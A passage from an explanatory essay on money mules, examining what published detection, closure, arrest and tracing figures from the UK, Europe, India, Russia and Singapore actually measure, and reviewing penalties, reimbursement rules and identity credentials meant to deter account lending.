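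One possible remedy is to look for unusual accounts without using labels. Lorenz, Silva and colleagues (2020) tried this on Bitcoin transactions in *Machine learning methods to detect money laundering in the Bitcoin blockchain* and found that it failed because the illicit transactions lay within clusters of ordinary ones. Bank data may differ, but a mule who behaves like other customers will be hard to find this way. Ahmad and Deodhar propose positive-unlabelled learning, in which the model treats confirmed mules as mules and everyone else as unknown. This avoids teaching the model that missed mules are legitimate customers, though its known examples still come from past investigations.

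A bank could estimate how many mules it misses by investigating a random sample of unflagged accounts, but the sample would have to be very large. In the example with 1,000 mules in a million accounts, the detector misses 97 mules, which are spread among about 994,000 unflagged accounts. Analysts would have to check roughly 100,000 of these accounts to find ten mules, and they would need to recognise each one from records that did not trigger the detector.

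## What the published detection figures measure

Checking unflagged accounts on that scale would be expensive. The figures that banks, regulators and software companies publish are instead based on mules they already know about. It is easy to mistake such a figure for a detection rate, which would be

detection rate = mule accounts found / all mule accounts.

Each published figure measures something narrow: how many accounts firms closed, how many closures they reported to other firms, how many mules passed the application check, how long an account lasted, or how much money moved or was stopped.

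### Accounts closed

The largest British count comes from a review the FCA published in September 2026. The FCA surveyed 35 firms, including high-street banks, newer "challenger" banks and payment companies. The firms closed the accounts of 184,935 suspected mules in 2023, 233,269 in 2024 and 238,396 in 2025. About 92% of these closures involved personal accounts, according to the review as quoted in LBC's *Rise in middle-aged money mules*.

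Closures rose 26% in 2024 and 2% in 2025. The FCA cautions that the increase may reflect growing customer numbers and better detection, so mules have not necessarily become a larger share of customers.

The ages of these customers also shifted sharply in 2025, although the total number of closures changed little. Closures among customers in their forties rose by 11,514, or 45%, while the total rose by only 5,127, so closures among everybody else must have fallen by more than 6,000. Recruiters may have turned to older people, or banks may have started looking for mules among them.

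The published figures count *suspected* mules. A bank can close an account without proving that the customer is a mule, so the totals must include some innocent customers, and nobody has published how many.

### Closures reported to other firms

A mule who loses one account can apply for another elsewhere, so many British firms share cases through the National Fraud Database, which Cifas runs. According to the FCA's *Firms’ use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)* (2025), 25 firms removed 194,084 mules between January 2022 and September 2023 but reported only 37% of them, about 72,000, to the database.

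Both figures cover the same 21 months, so 194,084 is not an annual total. Comparing it with the 184,935 closures in 2023 doesn't show that muling declined, because the two counts come from different groups of firms and nine months of 2023 fall into both.

One firm reported 6% of the mules it removed, while some reported more than 66%. A few firms screened customers against the database but submitted no cases. This range suggests that the 37% figure depends heavily on firms' policies. Some firms did not report attempted frauds, small losses, customers of certain ages, or mules who received the money from another mule rather than from the victim.

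The database's standard of proof also keeps many mules out. To report a customer, a firm must have evidence that the customer knew the money was, or might be, the proceeds of crime. This rules out unwitting mules, and firms told the FCA that willing participation was hard to prove. The FCA examined a sample of cases firms had chosen not to report and thought that nearly a third met the standard. If the same were true of all unreported closures, firms should have reported about 57% of the mules they removed. The other 43% would still be missing from the database, which would make it easier for them to open accounts elsewhere.

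The requirement also helps explain the UK government's figure of over 39,000 mule-like accounts in 2022. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarising the FCA's 2023 review, describes these as accounts that firms reported to the database. This fits the later review's 72,000 reports in 21 months, or about 41,000 a year. The same 25 firms removed about 111,000 mules a year, so the 39,000 figure greatly understates how many accounts banks considered suspicious.

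Reports have since fallen, while closures rose slightly in 2025. Cifas recorded a 17% drop in reports in the first half of that year, mostly because of fewer cases among people under 30, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat*. Analysts attributed the drop to guidance that encourages firms to treat vulnerable customers more carefully, not to a decline in muling. Mondaq's *FCA Money Mules Review* (2026) says that the regulator's latest review also highlights falling reporting rates. Someone who followed only the database would think the problem was shrinking.

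A report may not reach the mule's other banks either. The FCA found that only one of the firms it reviewed checked existing customers against the database in real time. One firm failed to notice for more than two years that one of its customers had been reported by another firm.

### Caught at application

A guest article on the website of the banking trade body UK Finance claims that application checks miss 75% of would-be mules, and that banks take an average of eight months to intercept mules among existing customers. The article gives no source for either figure, but both resemble results that the data company Synectics announced in a press release, apparently in November 2024. The release appears in FF News' *Three-Quarters of Money Mules Evade Early Detection*.

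Synectics worked with three high-street banks to test continuous screening, in which software keeps checking customers against fraud records and looks for suspicious changes after they have opened an account. It estimated that adding this to the banks' application checks and periodic reviews could detect 285% more mules. For every 100 mules the existing checks found, the combination would find 385. The existing checks would have missed 285 of those 385, or 74%, which is probably where the 75% figure comes from.

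The calculation supports a weaker claim than the one in the guest article. Synectics calls the 285% an extrapolation and does not say how many accounts or mules it studied. Its comparison also includes periodic reviews, so it does not isolate the mules that the application check missed. The 385 mules include only those that at least one method would find. If continuous screening also misses some mules, the existing checks miss more than 74% of all mules.

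Another version of the announcement, Finextra's *Three quarters of money mules evade early detection*, says that continuous checks uncover "75% more mule activity". That would mean the existing checks had missed only 43% of mules (75 out of 175), not the three quarters in the title. The 285% in the FF News version suggests that "75% more" is a slip.

It is also unclear how many of the flagged customers were really mules. Synectics says the most successful bank referred 2% of cases for investigation with "a false positive rate of just 1.25", but gives no unit. If the figure means 1.25 false alarms for every mule, 44% of the referrals were correct, but if it means that 1.25% of referrals were false alarms, almost 99% were correct.

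Even an accurate figure could include mules whom banks had no way to catch at application. The student who opened an account honestly and lent it ten days later would count as missed at application, even if nobody had approached her by then. Synectics itself concludes that poor screening at the start is not the main reason banks miss mules. Its 75% figure therefore mostly supports monitoring accounts after they open, and Synectics recommends continuous screening for that purpose.

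### Time until closure

The two sources also define the eight-month figure differently. In the Synectics release, it is the median "time to mule", the time an account lies dormant or is used legitimately before it becomes a mule account. In the guest article, it is the average time until a bank intercepts the mule. If someone lends an account eight months after opening it and the bank intercepts the mule two months later, the first measure is eight months and the second is ten.

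Account age at closure is a third measure. Minfin's *238 тисяч підозрілих рахунків за рік* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the FCA's latest review, says that firms closed almost half of the suspected mule accounts within a year of opening, though many at traditional banks had been open for more than two years. The median age at closure was therefore a little over a year, which is compatible with the Synectics figure. In Regulation Asia's *Indonesian banks warn mule accounts are bypassing scam controls*, an Indonesian bank's compliance head described a faster pattern, in which accounts lie dormant for two or three months and become active in the fourth or fifth. This is one person's description of what the bank sees.

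All of these figures leave out mules whom nobody has found. Suppose four people open accounts on the same day and later become mules. Their bank catches three of them after 4, 8 and 12 months, so its average time to detection is 8 months, however long the fourth continues. If the bank catches the fourth after 36 months, the average rises to 15 months, which looks worse even though the bank has caught another mule. To correct for this, the bank would have to include mule accounts that are still open, and it doesn't know which those are.

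The more useful number for a controller would be the time from an account's first misuse to its closure. An account's age at closure doesn't measure this, because it may include years of honest use. Synectics found that active mules typically had only two weeks between their first and third offences, while the FCA says criminals had used some accounts repeatedly before firms closed them. Neither finding shows how long an account usually stays usable.

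*Mule account handovers in 2026* (Macovei, 2026) reports a survey of more than 500 fraud and risk professionals in the United States and Europe, in which only 16% of institutions caught account handovers before anything suspicious had happened. This is a share of institutions, not of mules, and it relies on what staff say about their own institution's performance. A bank that catches most handovers early might give the same answer as one that catches a few.

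### Money moved and money stopped

Closing a mule account doesn't necessarily save any of the money that passed through it. According to the guest article, RUSI, a British security think tank, found that less than 15% of the funds linked to money mules stayed in an account for more than 24 hours. The data came from Lloyds Bank and cover only known mules, but they show that little may be left by the time a bank acts.

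The Irish Times, citing the banks' FraudSMART programme, reports that more than €7 million was laundered through Irish mule accounts in the year to June 2026, or about €1.30 per resident. This almost certainly omits accounts that the banks had not found. The National Crime Agency's estimate for mules in the UK is more than £10 billion a year, or about £145 per resident. Muling is unlikely to be a hundred times rarer in Ireland, given how many young adults there report approaches from recruiters. The totals probably differ so much because the Irish figure adds up known cases, while the UK figure is an attempt to estimate the full amount.

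India publishes a figure for payments stopped. The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, part of the Home Ministry, keeps a registry of suspects that it shares with banks. By 31 January 2026 it had identified 2.737 million "Layer-1" mule accounts and helped prevent transactions worth more than 95 billion rupees, according to a ministry reply to parliament quoted in ANI's *Fraudsters shift to India-based mule accounts to move stolen money* (2026).

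The 2.737 million figure covers only layer-1 accounts, which receive money directly from the victim, so it leaves out accounts further along the chain. It is also a running total, so it can't be compared with Britain's annual closures. And the registry may help to stop a payment without saving the victim any money, if the fraudster persuades the victim to try again with a different account.

### The missing denominator

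The table sets out what each figure is a share of, where it is a share at all.

| Question | Figure and source | Denominator | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught at application? | About 75% missed (FF News) | Mules that the old or new checks would find at three banks | Omits mules that both miss |
| Time before misuse? | Median of eight months (FF News) | Mules identified at three banks | Omits mules never found |
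| Age at closure? | Almost half under a year (Minfin) | Closed accounts | Omits mule accounts still open |
| Caught before suspicious activity? | 16% of institutions (Macovei) | Institutions surveyed | Relies on firms' own claims |
| Accounts closed? | 238,396 in 2025 (FCA) | None: a count from 35 firms | Rises with customers and with effort |
| Closures reported to other firms? | 37% (FCA) | 194,084 mules removed by 25 firms | Omits mules whose knowledge is hard to prove |
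| Accounts shared with banks? | 2.737 million (ANI) | None: a running total | Covers direct recipients only |
| Money stopped? | Over 95 billion rupees (ANI) | None: a running total | Thieves may try again |
| Money moved? | Over €7 million (The Irish Times) | None: an annual total | Probably covers known accounts only |

None of these figures is a detection rate, because none is divided by the total number of mule accounts. A detection model's recall has the same limitation, and the Home Office survey can't supply that total because its respondents were self-selected.

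Without the total number of mule accounts, it is unclear whether the detection rate is rising or falling. Suppose a country has 500,000 mule accounts and its banks close 40% of them, or 200,000. The next year it has 800,000 and the banks close 26%, or 208,000. Closures have risen by 4%, but the detection rate has fallen by more than a third. The British figures would look much the same whether banks were catching a larger or a smaller share of mule accounts.

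A survey that adds up closures from different firms may also count the same person several times. Synectics found that mules offended an average of 3.6 times across different institutions. If every offence led to a closure at a different surveyed firm, the 238,396 closures in 2025 would represent only about 66,000 people. The real number is probably higher. It matters whether a detection rate refers to accounts or people, because a bank may close one of a mule's accounts while three others stay open.

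### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists have a way to estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch another batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. The same reasoning works with two lists of mules. If one list has *n*₁ names, the other has *n*₂, and *m* names appear on both, the estimated total is

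*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

In an invented example, a group of banks has a list of 1,000 mules and the police have a list of 800, with 200 names in common. The banks have therefore found 200 of the 800 people on the police list, or 25%. If they have found the same share of all mules, their 1,000 names are 25% of the total, which is then 4,000. The two lists contain 1,600 different people, so neither the banks nor the police have found the other 2,400.

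The method assumes that being on one list does not change a mule's chance of being on the other, but it usually does. Banks report suspicious customers to the authorities, and the police ask banks about suspects, so names pass from one list to the other. Banks and police are also both more likely to notice conspicuous mules. Either effect increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the police ignore people whose accounts a bank has already closed, that reduces the overlap and can make the estimate too high.

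| Names on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 400 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 4,000 |
| 50 | 16,000 |

The size of the error follows from a small change to the formula. Let *k* be the police's chance of finding a mule who is on the banks' list, divided by their chance of finding any mule. Then

true total = *k* × *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

If the lists are independent, *k* is 1 and the original formula is correct. But suppose there are another 6,000 mules whom neither the banks nor the police can detect, perhaps because they move money that no victim will report. The lists and their overlap stay the same, so the formula still gives 4,000, but the true total is now 10,000. The police have found 20% of the mules on the banks' list but only 8% of all mules, so *k* is 2.5. Nobody could calculate *k* from the two lists alone, because the 8% depends on the total they are trying to find.

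The FCA's closures and database reports are an extreme case of dependence. Firms reported about 72,000 of the 194,084 mules they had removed, so every one of those reports is also on the list of removals. The formula then gives

194,084 × 72,000 / 72,000 = 194,084,

which would mean that the banks had found every mule in the country.

Even better lists must cover the same period, because many people act as mules for less than a month. The names must also match reliably. If 50 of the 200 shared names in the invented example were missed because of different spellings, the estimate would rise from 4,000 to about 5,300. A third list can help statisticians estimate some of the dependence between the other two, but it can't reveal a group of mules missing from all three.

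A recruiter's own records would make a much better second list, because they would include mules whether or not the banks had detected them. If police seized a phone with details of 300 mules, and banks had already closed the accounts of 90 of them for muling, the detection rate for that recruiter's mules would be 30%. That rate could still be unrepresentative, because police are more likely to catch a careless recruiter, whose mules may be easier for banks to spot. Police may also have found the recruiter through one of the closed accounts.

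## From a closed account to its controller

A recruiter's phone would do more than help to estimate how many mules there are. It would also help with *tracing*, which means getting from a detected front to the controller. Most cases start with less, often just a closed account in the name of someone who may know very little about where the money went. The figure that would measure success is

tracing rate = detected fronts whose controller investigators identify / all detected fronts.

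No bank, regulator or police force seems to publish how often a closed account leads investigators to the person who controlled it. The available evidence covers how far investigators can follow the money, how many recruiters they find, and whom they arrest.

### What each bank sees

In an invented case, a victim sends £5,000 to a mule at one bank. Ten minutes later the mule sends £4,800 to a second mule at another bank, who sends £4,600 to a third mule elsewhere, and the third spends it by card. According to Rowe's *FCA on money mules*, the person the victim pays is called a first-generation mule, and later recipients are called second-generation mules.

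If the victim complains, the first bank knows about the fraud and where the money went next. The second bank sees only £4,800 arriving from one individual and £4,600 leaving for another, and the third sees a customer receive a transfer and then go shopping. None of them sees who instructed the mules.

Banks can ask one another for help, but investigators may lose the trail at each step. If, for example, they had an 80% chance of following the money from each account to the next, they would reach the third account in 64% of cases and the fifth in 41% (0.8⁴). Real chains also split and merge. Even when investigators reach the last account, its holder is probably another front.

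In 2025 the FCA set up a working group with 22 regulated firms, and the group looked at 140 cases covering seven types of fraud. The FCA found that criminals usually cash out between the second and fifth account, most often by card. With cards, they make many small purchases or larger payments to local shops and businesses, which can look like ordinary spending. Cryptocurrency cash-outs were fewer but larger, according to LBC.

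The FCA's announcement does not say how the group chose its cases or how many of them led to a controller. Investigators can locate a cash-out only if they follow the money that far, so the typical chain may be longer than these cases suggest.

The FCA sees the repeated use of some accounts for both fraud and muling as a sign of established criminal infrastructure rather than isolated incidents. Reuse can help investigators, because an account that received money from five victims links five complaints that might otherwise have stayed separate.

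### How money left mule accounts at Lloyds

RUSI studied one step of the chain in more detail, using Lloyds Bank data on £7.2 million that left the accounts of known mules between 17 June and 11 August 2024.

| Way out | Share of the money | Number of payments | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster Payments (near-instant UK bank transfers) | 57% | 7,631 | £532 |
| Debit card | 18% | 12,336 | £107 |
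| Inter-account transfers | 11% | – | – |
| Cash withdrawals | 10% | – | – |
| Other | 4% | – | – |

More than half of the money that these mules received left within an hour, and about 28% left within 15 minutes.

Three firms received 38% of the Faster Payments by value, and one of them received 20%. All three offer banking or money transfers through apps and websites. RUSI's interviewees thought that some smaller firms had weaker checks on new customers and that criminals took advantage of this. The concentration could also make tracing easier, because investigators with records from Lloyds and these three firms could follow about a fifth of all the money in the study one step further.

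Some payments went to "banking-as-a-service" providers, which let other companies offer accounts under their own brand. The provider is one step removed from the customer, so an investigator may need an extra inquiry to learn who holds the account. RUSI counts over 450 of these payments and gives their share as 10%, but 450 is about 6% of the 7,631 Faster Payments.

Many of the card payments were for food, drink and taxis, so some of the stolen money probably paid for someone's living expenses and never reached the controller. But the largest recipient of card payments was an international remittance business, and the third largest was a cryptocurrency exchange. Identified card purchases of cryptocurrency came to about £58,500, less than 1% of the money. This figure may understate cryptocurrency's role, because the data cover the money only as it leaves Lloyds and a later mule may convert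 it.

Lloyds funded the study, which covers only one bank. RUSI checked the results against interviews and earlier research where it could. It concluded that reconstructing the flow of money from a single fraud is likely to be almost impossible, and that studying combined flows is more useful.

### What a mule can tell the police

Police can also ask the mule who was behind the payments, but the mule may know little. Harry knew only a stranger from Snapchat, and Claire knew only a friend and someone she had spoken to by phone. A mule like this can give police a username or a phone number, but the recruiter may have registered it in somebody else's name.

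If a mule acted at a friend's request, police have a real person to question, but the friend may be another mule passing on instructions. Complicit mules may know more, though they have an obvious reason not to talk. Nobody seems to have measured how often a mule can identify anyone above the recruiter.

Some other fronts are better witnesses. Dawn, the invented straw director, could point to the man next door. A front who has to cooperate for longer is likely to learn more about the person giving the orders, unless all their contact is remote.

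### Recruiters found in Europe's yearly operations

Europol, the European Union's police agency, supports the European Money Mule Action, an international operation against mules and their recruiters. Police and banks in more than 20 countries work on it together for several weeks or months. The table combines results from the European Banking Federation (2020, 2021), its *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and its *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*.

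| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Recruiters per 100 mules | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4,031 | 227 | 5.6 | 422 |
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1.8 | 1,803 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2.5 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 4.4 | 1,013 |

One recruiter may direct many mules, so even perfect police work could identify far fewer recruiters than mules. The ratio of identified recruiters to identified mules, between 2% and 6%, therefore doesn't show how often police get from a mule to a recruiter. In 2022 there were about 39 identified mules for each identified recruiter. If every recruiter had directed 39 of those mules, police could have found all the recruiters behind them. If every recruiter had directed ten, there would have been about 876 recruiters, and police would have found 25% of them. With two mules each, the share would be 5%. The published totals fit all of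 these possibilities, and they don't show whether the identified recruiters had directed the identified mules.

The ratio also depends on what police are looking for. In 2017 the operation began to target organisers as well as mules. During one action week that year, police identified 766 mules and 59 recruiters or organisers, according to the Spanish banking association AEB's *159 arrests and 766 money mules identified in global action week* (2017). That is almost eight recruiters or organisers per 100 mules, more than in any year in the table. Between 2020 and 2021, the number of mules more than quadrupled, while the number of recruiters rose by 43%. This may be because a bank can supply a list of suspicious accounts fairly quickly, whereas finding a recruiter takes an investigation.

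Some of that work happens after the totals come out. AEB's *More than 2,800 banks and financial institutions take part* (2023) reports that the 2023 operation had launched 4,659 investigations. Any recruiters police identified later would be missing from the table.

The ratio was very different in a Hungarian case. Infosecurity Magazine's *Euro Cops Bust $47m Money Laundering Operation* reports that police investigated a network of at least 44 people, ten of whom organised the operation while the rest acted as mules, or about 29 organisers per 100 mules. That investigation covered a single network, whereas the European operations count mules from many. The Hungarian ratio isn't a tracing rate either, because police had already penetrated the network.

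Identifying every recruiter would not be enough to identify every controller. A recruiter may know the person he works for only by a username, and the people who organise the laundering may serve separate groups of fraudsters.

### Arrests and charges

The European arrest totals are of limited use because the announcements don't separate mules from recruiters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Arrest 1800 in Major Money Laundering Crackdown* made this point about the 2021 operation. In 2022, even if police had arrested all 222 recruiters, at least 91% of the people arrested would not have been recruiters.

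British data have the same problem. Researchers at Cardiff University and the University of the West of England used freedom-of-information requests to get figures from 36 police forces in England and Wales. Cardiff University's *Most money laundering arrests involve people under the age of 30* (2026) reports 14,493 money laundering arrests between January 2020 and January 2025, and 7,735 charges. That is about 53 charges for every 100 arrests, but one person can face several charges, so the share of arrested people who were charged may be lower.

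Adults under 30 made up 62% of those arrested. Police interviewed by the researchers linked this to the recruitment of young people as mules, but the figures cover all money laundering and do not separate mules from the people who direct them.

The 36 forces made about 2,900 arrests a year, while the firms in the FCA's survey closed 184,935 suspected mule accounts in 2023. Even if every arrest had concerned a mule, there would have been only about one for every 64 closures. The comparison is rough because some forces are missing, the closures cover the whole UK, and one person may lose several accounts. But it suggests that most closures never lead to an arrest, let alone to a controller.

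Arrests also depend on where police put their effort. Leicestershire's force recorded 485 offences of concealing or moving criminal property, more than the 404 recorded by London's Metropolitan Police, which serves several times as many people. Samantha Mapston, one of the researchers, says enforcement is uneven and driven by resources, and that the criminal justice system copes better with simpler cases. A mule's case is often fairly simple, since the bank records already show the suspect's name and the money. Her colleague Nicholas Ryder warns that the wider criminal networks may be getting overlooked.

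### How police reached a Romanian group

Eurojust (2025), the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together across borders, describes a case in which investigators got well beyond individual mules, to a group based in Romania. The group made at least €3 million by emailing false invoices that seemed to come from real companies. It recruited hundreds of mules and sent them to the UK to open bank accounts. It also laundered some of the money remotely from Romania, using British SIM cards, forged British residence papers and VPN connections, which can make a computer appear to be in another country.

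On 9 April 2025, police searched 31 places in Romania and five houses in the UK. Romanian authorities took what Eurojust calls "preventative measures" against 13 suspects and froze several properties, and British police arrested seven people. The investigation was still under way, and Eurojust does not say which of the 20 suspects ran the group or what evidence led to them. But its account suggests several reasons the investigation succeeded.

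Romanian investigators had started in 2020 with the fraud, which dated back to 2018, rather than with a single suspicious account. They and their partners eventually identified 113 victims, whose payments gave them many starting points for tracing the same network. A British bank that closed one of the accounts would have known about one customer and perhaps one or two victims.

The Romanian, British and French authorities also formed a joint investigation team, which lets countries share evidence without a formal request for each item. The bank accounts were in the UK and the suspected organisers were mostly in Romania, so neither country could easily have built the case alone. Europol provided analysts and paid for meetings.

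The group's methods probably helped too. Somebody had to recruit hundreds of people and arrange their journeys, which creates travel records and many possible witnesses. A group that recruits strangers online and uses their existing accounts would leave less of this evidence.

The investigation ran for five years before the searches. Police could not put that much work into each of the hundreds of thousands of accounts that British firms close, and many of those accounts may never be connected to a larger case. When Spanish police arrested 34 suspected members of the criminal group Black Axe, Europol listed "dispersed small cases" among the difficulties, along with cross-border activity and crimes that look like ordinary local offences (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Europol Leads Global Crackdown on Black Axe Cybercrime Gang, 34 Arrested*).

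### From linked fronts to a name

Bank data are well suited to linking fronts to one another through shared devices, recipients or ways of cashing out. The FCA has reviewed a tool that traces the proceeds of fraud across Faster Payments and can reveal links that a graph model within one bank would miss. In Germany, Commerzbank, Deutsche Bank and the savings banks' association have set up a joint venture to spot suspicious flows between institutions, according to UA.News' *Large-scale raids were conducted in 12 European countries*.

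Even a complete map of the payments might contain only the names of fronts. To identify a controller, investigators need evidence of who gave the orders, operated the accounts or kept the money, and each kind of evidence can lead them to someone at the wrong level of the network.

| Evidence | What it may show | Why it may not identify the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Several accounts used from one device | The same person or group operates them | The device may belong to a recruiter |
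| Several accounts paying the same account | The fronts serve one network | The recipient may be another front |
| Messages with instructions | Who directs the mule | The sender may use a false name or pass on orders |
| Phones, SIM cards and bank cards found in a search | Who operates the accounts | The occupant may be a paid helper |
| Houses, jewellery or other purchases | Who benefits from the money | A straw owner may hold the property |

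Searches can provide several of these at once. The Brussels Times' *Spain arrests dozen suspects in scheme abusing Ukrainian refugee women* reports that, after a two-year investigation, police seized 88 phones, 20 computers and 500 SIM cards, and froze, blocked or identified 153 bank accounts in 11 countries. Members of the group had allegedly accompanied Ukrainian women to open accounts in Spain and sent them home shortly afterwards. A woman who went to a bank with a suspect can identify him, and a phone that received her account's security codes could connect him to the account after she had left.

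Those searches were possible because the suspects kept their equipment in places that police could find and enter. Investigators found the laptops when they searched Christina Chapman's home, but the workers who used them were overseas. Even when investigators identify suspects, they may be unable to arrest them. Eight people indicted with Kejia and Zhenxing Wang, for example, remained at large.

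## Rules meant to stop people lending their identity

Police seldom reach the controller, so most of the recent rules put pressure on the front or on the bank that holds the front's account. They are meant to discourage people from lending an account, stop known mules from opening another, or make a borrowed account less useful. Nobody can count all the fronts, so governments judge these rules by reported scams, losses and detected mules.

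### Penalties and bans

Singapore punishes mules more harshly than most countries. Since 30 December 2025, its courts have had to sentence scammers and recruiters for scam syndicates to at least six strokes of the cane, and they can sentence mules to up to 12. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* reports that offenders caned so far received one to three strokes, with prison sentences averaging 26 months. Those counts are below the six-stroke minimum, so the people caned were presumably all mules or others who had supplied phone lines or logins.

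Singapore also restricts what mules can do afterwards. Under its Facility Restriction Framework, in force since October 2025, they may lose access to some banking services and phone lines. Since July 2026, the restrictions can also stop them from using Singpass, the national digital identity, to open bank accounts or register companies. By the end of June 2026, the framework covered 1,423 money mules, 1,439 people who had supplied phone lines and 53 "corporate mules". The restrictions make it harder for a known mule to supply a second account, but a recruiter can look for someone without a record.

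Scams in Singapore have become less common, but the decline began before either measure.

| First half of | Scam cases | Change on a year earlier | Losses | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 26,563 | +16.2% | S$522.4 million | +68.8% |
| 2025 | 19,644 | −26.0% | S$500.2 million | −4.3% |
| 2026 | 16,821 | −14.4% | S$410.6 million | −17.9% |

After the new rules, the number of cases fell more slowly than before, but losses fell faster. Singapore also ordered Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation scams, so the totals don't isolate the effect of caning or account bans.

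Russians call a mule a *dropper*. *On the criminal liability of droppers under Russian law* says prosecutors used to struggle with these cases because a mule could take part without knowing the money was stolen. Since July 2025, an amended article of the Criminal Code has let prosecutors charge mules even if they were not involved in the fraud. Penalties include fines of up to 300,000 roubles and up to three years in prison, according to a leaflet by the security company Solar.

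Official counts of Russian mules have since fallen, though by very different amounts. In Interfax's *ЦБ РФ фиксирует спад числа выявляемых дропов более чем в два раза* (2026), a central bank official says that the bank identified about 100,000 mule accounts a month in 2025 and no more than 40,000 by September 2026. He also says that minors held 156,000 of the accounts identified in the first half of 2025, or 26%, and 50,000 in the first half of 2026, or 16%. These figures imply that the total fell by 48%, from about 600,000 to about 310,000. Rosfinmonitoring, Russia's financial intelligence unit, reports a fall of only 15% over the same period, according to РИА Новости's *Росфинмониторинг сообщил о снижении числа дропов на 15 процентов* (2026). The two bodies may be counting different things, such as newly opened accounts in one case and people in the other.

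Rosfinmonitoring also says the value of suspicious transactions involving mules fell by 60%. If both its figures are right, the average mule moved about 53% less money. This fits the central bank official's claim that a mule who once lasted six weeks at a bank now lasts about a minute at one with proper controls. If mules are the bottleneck, this lowers *n*, the number of thefts one account can absorb, so criminals need more mules to move the same amount.

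The criminal law may explain only part of the fall in detected mules. Banks introduced real-time monitoring at around the same time, and since August 2025 they have needed a parent's consent to open an account for anyone aged 14 to 18. Fewer detections could also mean that more mules escape notice. The value of thefts from bank customers rose by 6.4% in 2025, according to the Bank of Russia's *Measures to counter cyber fraud* (2026), though the law was in force for only half of that year.

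### Making the receiving bank pay

Britain has put financial pressure on banks that hold mules' accounts. Since October 2024, banks and payment firms have had to reimburse eligible customers who were tricked into sending money through Faster Payments, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the payment each pay half. If a mule receives £5,000 from a victim, the mule's bank can now lose £2,500.

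Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator that introduced the rule, estimates that the value of these scams was about 21% (£73 million a year) lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. The estimate allows for the usual summer peak, but there was no comparison group because the rule applied to all firms at once. It also counts only scams that victims reported within six months, so it is a poor guide to investment scams, which may take 18 months on average to report. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month, then rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of smaller scams.

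The differences between firms are better evidence that the rule mattered. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. The firms with the highest rates had the most to lose from sharing the cost, but they also had the most room to improve, and a firm that had an unusually bad 2023 would probably have looked better later anyway. However, one firm told Frontier that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" it had made in fraud controls. Another said that without the rule, it would not have been making major changes "on the mule side" at the time.

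Under the equal split, liability stops at the first mule's bank. If that mule forwards the money to a second mule at another bank, the second bank owes nothing. Firms reported fewer new measures against onward transfers than against incoming scam payments, which is what these incentives would produce. The rule also gives a bank no reason to look for fronts who handle money that no victim will claim back.

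Frontier estimates that firms' extra costs are £44 million to £56 million a year, less than the £73 million reduction in scams. That comparison does not include the trouble caused to honest customers when cautious banks freeze or close their accounts.

### Registers, limits and face checks

Other countries are building shared lists of suspects like Britain's National Fraud Database. Police in Singapore tested one by giving selected banks the account numbers and holders' details from scam cases. For every account the police shared, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported. This is promising, but the police do not say how many accounts the trial covered or how many of the extra accounts belonged to innocent people.

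Russian banks must send the central bank details of fraudulent transactions, including who received the money, according to the Bank of Russia's *Individuals and companies may challenge entry of their details in database* (2024). www1.ru's *Fighting Droppers* (2025) reports that since May 2025, people listed as mules have been able to transfer at most 100,000 roubles a month. The limit makes detected mules less useful but doesn't affect those no bank has noticed. From September 2027, Russia will also limit each person to 20 bank cards, which should stop one front from supplying dozens. The card limit has no results yet, and no published figure isolates the effect of the transfer limit.

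Since July 2024, banks in Vietnam have had to check the customer's face for online transfers above 10 million dong (about $400), or once a day's transfers pass 20 million. This should stop a recruiter who has only a mule's login, like Harry's, but not one who directs a mule like Claire. A controller can also spread the money across enough accounts to stay under both limits. Vietnam does not seem to have published an evaluation comparable to Britain's, so how much the rule affects mules is unknown.

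### Credentials that prove a user is a distinct human

Online platforms have a related problem with people who open thousands of fake accounts, which some designers want to solve with proof-of-personhood credentials. An issuer checks that the applicant is a real human who doesn't already have a credential, for example by scanning an iris or checking a passport, and puts a cryptographic credential on the person's phone. A website can then confirm that a visitor has a valid credential and hasn't already used it to register there, without learning the visitor's name. The credential shows that its holder is a real person and distinct from every other holder, but like a bank's identity check, it doesn't show who decides what the account does.

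People have already sold such credentials. In 2023, sellers in China offered World IDs, which are issued after an iris scan by the company now called World. The company acknowledged that some people had taken money to have their eyes scanned for a credential that went to someone else's phone. Puja Ohlhaver, Mikhail Nikulin and Paula Berman studied Idena, a blockchain network whose members prove they are human by solving puzzles at the same moment. They found organisers who paid people to take the test and controlled the resulting accounts. People might be less willing to sell a credential that they also needed for their own bank or job, but neither case tests this.

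Designers reply that a credential can be useful even if some people sell it. If each person can get only one, somebody who wants 10,000 fake users has to find 10,000 real people. At $20 each, that would cost $200,000, whereas new email addresses cost almost nothing. But this protection works only when the controller needs many identities. A controller who wants one bank account or one freelance profile needs only one person, and could pay that person well.

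Another countermeasure is to recheck the holder's face from time to time. The controller then has to keep paying the holder to cooperate, as already happens with rented work accounts. Some designs also let a person go back to the issuer to cancel a credential and get a new one. A seller could then take the money and cancel, which should make buyers wary, but regular payments would give the seller a reason to keep the credential active.

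### Fewer fronts or different ones

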